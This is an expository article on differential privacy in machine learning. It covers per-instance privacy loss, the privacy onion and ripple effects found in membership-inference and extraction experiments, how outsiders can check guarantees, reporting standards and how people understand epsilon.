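Suppose the hospital sends each patient a letter with their own ε. A patient who receives 4 when most people receive 0.3 has an unusual record, so anyone who sees the letter learns something about the patient's health. If a patient's ε rises from 0.3 to 2 after the hospital retrains the model, the patient can guess that someone similar has left the dataset.

A personal ε can even undo the noise completely. Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, study a version called ex-post per-instance privacy, which fixes the output as well as the dataset and the record. If training on D produced the output o, the loss for a person with record z is

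|ln(Pr[A(D) = o] / Pr[A(D ± z) = o])|,

where D ± z is the dataset with z added if it was absent and removed if it was present. For continuous outputs, probability densities take the place of probabilities. The loss measures how strongly this particular output points towards or away from the person's presence.

They show how an outsider could exploit this number. Say a clinic has 37 patients with some condition and publishes the count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10, which gives 42.3. Someone who has the condition but knows they are not in the data asks for their own loss and is told 0.048. For a count with Gaussian noise, the loss is |2o − 2Q − 1|/(2σ²), where o is the published count, Q is the true count and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Solving for Q gives either 37 or 46.6, and only 37 is a whole number, so the outsider learns the exact count.

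### A loss that people can calculate themselves

Redberg and Wang solve this by publishing a formula instead of a list of losses. The formula applies to objective perturbation, a training method for convex problems such as logistic regression. The trainer adds one random linear term to the objective function and then minimises the result, so the noise enters once instead of at every step.

A person's privacy loss under this method has three parts. The first depends on how unusual their record's inputs are compared with everyone else's, the second on the model's error on the record, and the third on how closely the random noise aligns with the record's gradient. Only the first and third involve other people's data, and both have upper limits that don't depend on that data. The penalty on large weights limits the first, and the known size of the noise limits the third except with a small probability.

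Anyone can therefore enter their own record and the published model into the formula to get an upper bound on their privacy loss. This uses no privacy budget, because the formula contains nothing about other people beyond what the model already revealed. People who pool their answers learn nothing more either.

The bound varies a lot between people. One example is logistic regression with ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶, the smallest penalty the method allows and a record of the maximum length. If the model correctly predicts the person's outcome with 99% confidence, the bound is below 0.03, more than 30 times smaller than the worst case. If the model gives the outcome a 50% chance, the first part of the formula alone contributes 0.69. The true loss is often far lower than this bound, and Redberg and Wang describe true losses as orders of magnitude below the worst-case guarantee.

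A trainer can estimate people's true privacy losses more accurately by also publishing noisy summaries of the data, but these summaries use up privacy budget. In a test on 30,000 credit card clients with a total ε of 1, Redberg and Wang used 0.2 for the model, 0.7 for a noisy gradient and 0.1 for a noisy measure of the loss function's curvature. This made the estimates more accurate but the model less accurate, because the model got only a fifth of the budget. When most of the budget went to the model, the estimates were little better than a bound that uses no extra budget, and sometimes worse. They recommend that bound for logistic regression and similar models unless the trainer needs especially precise privacy losses.

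This makes it possible to publish personal losses safely, at least for convex models. But the losses are not promises, because people learn them only after the model is public, when withdrawing no longer helps. In another experiment in the same paper, on wine quality data, the algorithm does not satisfy standard DP for any finite ε, yet every record gets a finite loss. An organisation could truthfully report those losses and still be unable to promise the next person who joins any limit on theirs.

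### Removing exposed records exposes others

An organisation might try to make its promise hold for everyone by removing the people most at risk from the data. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). They trained 200,000 models without privacy noise, each on a random half of the 50,000 images, and measured how often a strong membership inference attack succeeded on each image. Then they removed the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new models and attacked again.

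At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack had originally identified 1.5% of members. It had identified only 0.1% of the 45,000 images that would remain after the removal, so the removal should have made the attack 15 times less successful. After the model was retrained on those 45,000 images, the attack identified 0.6% of them, including some it had not identified before.

Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations:

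- Measurement noise was negligible. Two separate sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical scores, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same in both.
- The smaller dataset was not the cause, because removing 5,000 random images left the attack's success nearly unchanged.
- The network had not simply freed up room to memorise other images. Adding 5,000 randomly labelled pictures from another dataset should have filled that room again, but it did not protect the remaining images.
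- The effect persisted after they removed duplicates.

The cause seems to be local. An unusual image can become easier to attack when a few similar, even more unusual ones are removed. For ten images that became much easier to attack, removing 25 selected neighbours produced more than half of the increase in vulnerability. For ten images on which the attack had been almost useless, removing 25 neighbours raised its average advantage over guessing from 0.02 to 0.14, where 1 is a perfect attack.

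Language models behave similarly. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on text containing email addresses that each appeared once. They removed every address they could extract and trained again, and the new model revealed other addresses. After four rounds, the same prompts produced no more. Retraining on the unchanged data revealed fewer new addresses than retraining after a removal, so chance differences between runs do not explain the effect.

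A person's risk can also rise when strangers agree to share their own data. With one method of sampling text, Borkar and colleagues extracted 57 addresses from a model trained on half of their collection and 283 from a model trained on all of it. Some of the increase came from addresses that were already in the smaller dataset.

These experiments measure attacks rather than ε(D, x), and the models were trained without privacy noise, but they show that a person's exposure can change considerably when other people's records are added or removed. A statement such as "attacks on your record fail" describes one model trained on one dataset. If a company uses that result to refuse a deletion request, because the model seems to have kept nothing, later deletions may prove the company wrong. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker who controls some of the records could request the deletion of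 exactly those that hide a target.

Standard DP limits such changes but does not prevent them. If 5,000 people leave and the hospital retrains with the same settings, the ε for each remaining person is still valid for the new model, but it adds to the privacy loss from the old model. Modi and colleagues checked whether their filter, which drops outliers during private training, had exposed other records. They found none as exposed as the planted canary was in unfiltered training.

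### Who bears the risk

A guarantee that covers typical people leaves the risk with everyone else. Bayesian DP can promise a small ε to 99.999% of the population, which in a service with ten million users excludes about 100 people. Privacy loss is highest for people with rare illnesses, extreme incomes or unusual habits, so the same people are likely to be excluded in every release. They may also have the most to lose from disclosure, and they cannot tell from the published figure that they are excluded.

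Per-instance values at least let the trainer see such differences, like the 44.2% higher average ε for cats than for cars. A guarantee against weaker attackers leaves out a different group, people whose likely attacker is well informed. An abusive former partner may already know most of what is in a patient's medical record, so a limit based on a stranger's chance of guessing is of little use to the patient.

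Small groups tend to stand out in data and may therefore need more noise to protect them, according to Gary Howarth, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST. An average-case guarantee that sets the noise to suit the majority may give them too little.

Standard DP gives everyone the same limit, but it also makes models less accurate for small groups, because noise and clipping make it harder to learn patterns that appear in few records. Modi and colleagues treat this tension between privacy and fairness as well established. The person with a rare disease may get the same protection as everyone else but a model that works less well for them. Still, an organisation cannot take back a disclosure, while it can measure a loss of accuracy and correct it later, for example by collecting more data.

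### What an outsider can check

For DP-SGD, an outsider can recalculate ε from the noise multiplier, the sampling rate, the number of steps and δ. None of these has to depend on the data, so the trainer can publish them all. The outsider still has to trust that the program did what the trainer says, but can check for errors by inspecting the code and auditing it on other data.

The conditions of the other guarantees are harder to check:

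- Final-model DP needs evidence that nobody kept or leaked a checkpoint. An outsider cannot establish this from the released model.
- A per-instance ε generally requires the whole dataset, which is what the trainer is trying to protect. Redberg and Wang's free bound is an exception, because people can compute it for themselves.
- An average-case guarantee requires access to the data and a judgement about people too rare to appear in a sample. Even the trainer may be unable to check it.
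- In PAC privacy, anyone can convert the information budget into a limit on the attacker's success. Checking that the noise meets the budget means repeating the simulation on the private pool.
- A limit for weaker attackers usually rests on an ordinary DP guarantee, which an outsider can check, and on a claim about what attackers know, which nobody can.

Anyone with the data and the training code can easily reproduce an audit result. But Carlini and colleagues argue that the result should apply only to the exact dataset used to train the model, unless the organisation expects that dataset never to change.

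### What organisations should report

Guidance on reporting concentrates on standard DP. In March 2025, NIST published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues. It is meant to help organisations judge claims such as a vendor's assurance that nobody could ever be re-identified. Its flow charts and sample code show how noise affects privacy and accuracy, but each organisation has to decide how to balance the two.

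Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, interviewed 12 experts about a privacy label for DP, modelled on food nutrition labels. The experts agreed that a label needs ε, δ and the unit of privacy, meaning whether the guarantee protects a person, a device, a day's activity or a single record. Many also wanted it to give the deployment model, such as whether each device adds its own noise or a central organisation adds it later. The experts did not agree on what counts as a normal value for some of these parameters.

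Even specialists can misunderstand the unit of privacy. Dibia and colleagues describe a data release whose unit was so unclear that DP researchers thought the guarantee was weaker than it was, and the publishers had to explain it. Public registries of DP deployments now exist, but some still don't state the unit explicitly. The unit matters for a model like VaultGemma, whose ε of 2 covers one sequence of text, because a person may have written many sequences.

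Even with the right unit, ε and δ can be misleading. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) examines the settings of a published image classifier. An attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 10% can identify at most 61% of the members of its training set, but the bound that follows from ε and δ alone is 99.95%. Values of ε are also hard to compare when δ differs, because a method with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

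Gomez and colleagues propose publishing μ instead, the distance in standard deviations between two Gaussians that are at least as easy to tell apart as the two training runs. In the example, μ is about 1.56, and a reader can use it to calculate the limit for any false positive rate. For this classifier, the error rates calculated from μ are within about 0.1 percentage points of the attacker's, while those calculated from ε and δ can be off by more than 20. They also find that μ fits the algorithm behind the 2020 US census well, though it doesn't fit every method. Their proposal makes the reported risk much smaller without assuming anything about the data or the attacker's knowledge, so it offers some of what people want from the alternatives without weakening the protection of the people in the data.

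### What people understand

These labels are for specialists. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) observes that telling users a system has DP is meaningless without stating ε, and that users need an explanation to understand ε. It also concedes that a worst-case ε does not describe a user's particular situation. Per-instance values are attractive mainly because they address this gap.

In the studies that Dibia and colleagues review, written descriptions of DP did little to convey the guarantee, but illustrations and animations helped. Metaphors such as a blurred photograph improved understanding but also led some people to wrong conclusions. Franzen and colleagues found that stating the risk in numbers helped too, although people less comfortable with numbers often still struggled.

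A promising approach is to give the odds of an outcome with and without the person's data. For the coin-flip survey with ε = ln 3, an organisation could say that about 25 out of 100 people whose true answer is "no" will appear in the data as "yes", compared with 75 out of 100 whose true answer is "yes". *To share or not to share* (2023) used such frequencies to ask people what level of risk they would accept before giving sensitive text to a language system.

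*Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (2023) instead tested a way to help data controllers choose ε. Participants acting as controllers saw how the risk varied among the individuals in a dataset and then picked a value. This could help a controller notice a minority at high risk, which a single ε does not show. But the choice of ε then depends on the data, so the privacy accounting has to include that choice.

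Cyffers doubts that the public should have to interpret ε, and would leave the calculation to experts. Many people don't recognise that 1 in 10 is the same as 10 in 100, and even doctors make basic mistakes with probabilities. Cyffers also speculates, though nobody has tested the idea, that ε may suit human intuition better than other measures because people tend to notice how evidence changes a probability.

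Leaving the calculation to experts works better for standard DP than for the alternatives. An expert can work out what ε = 1 means for every patient and explain it once. With a guarantee about typical people, each patient would also need to know whether they are typical, and the expert could answer that only by comparing the patient's record with everyone else's.
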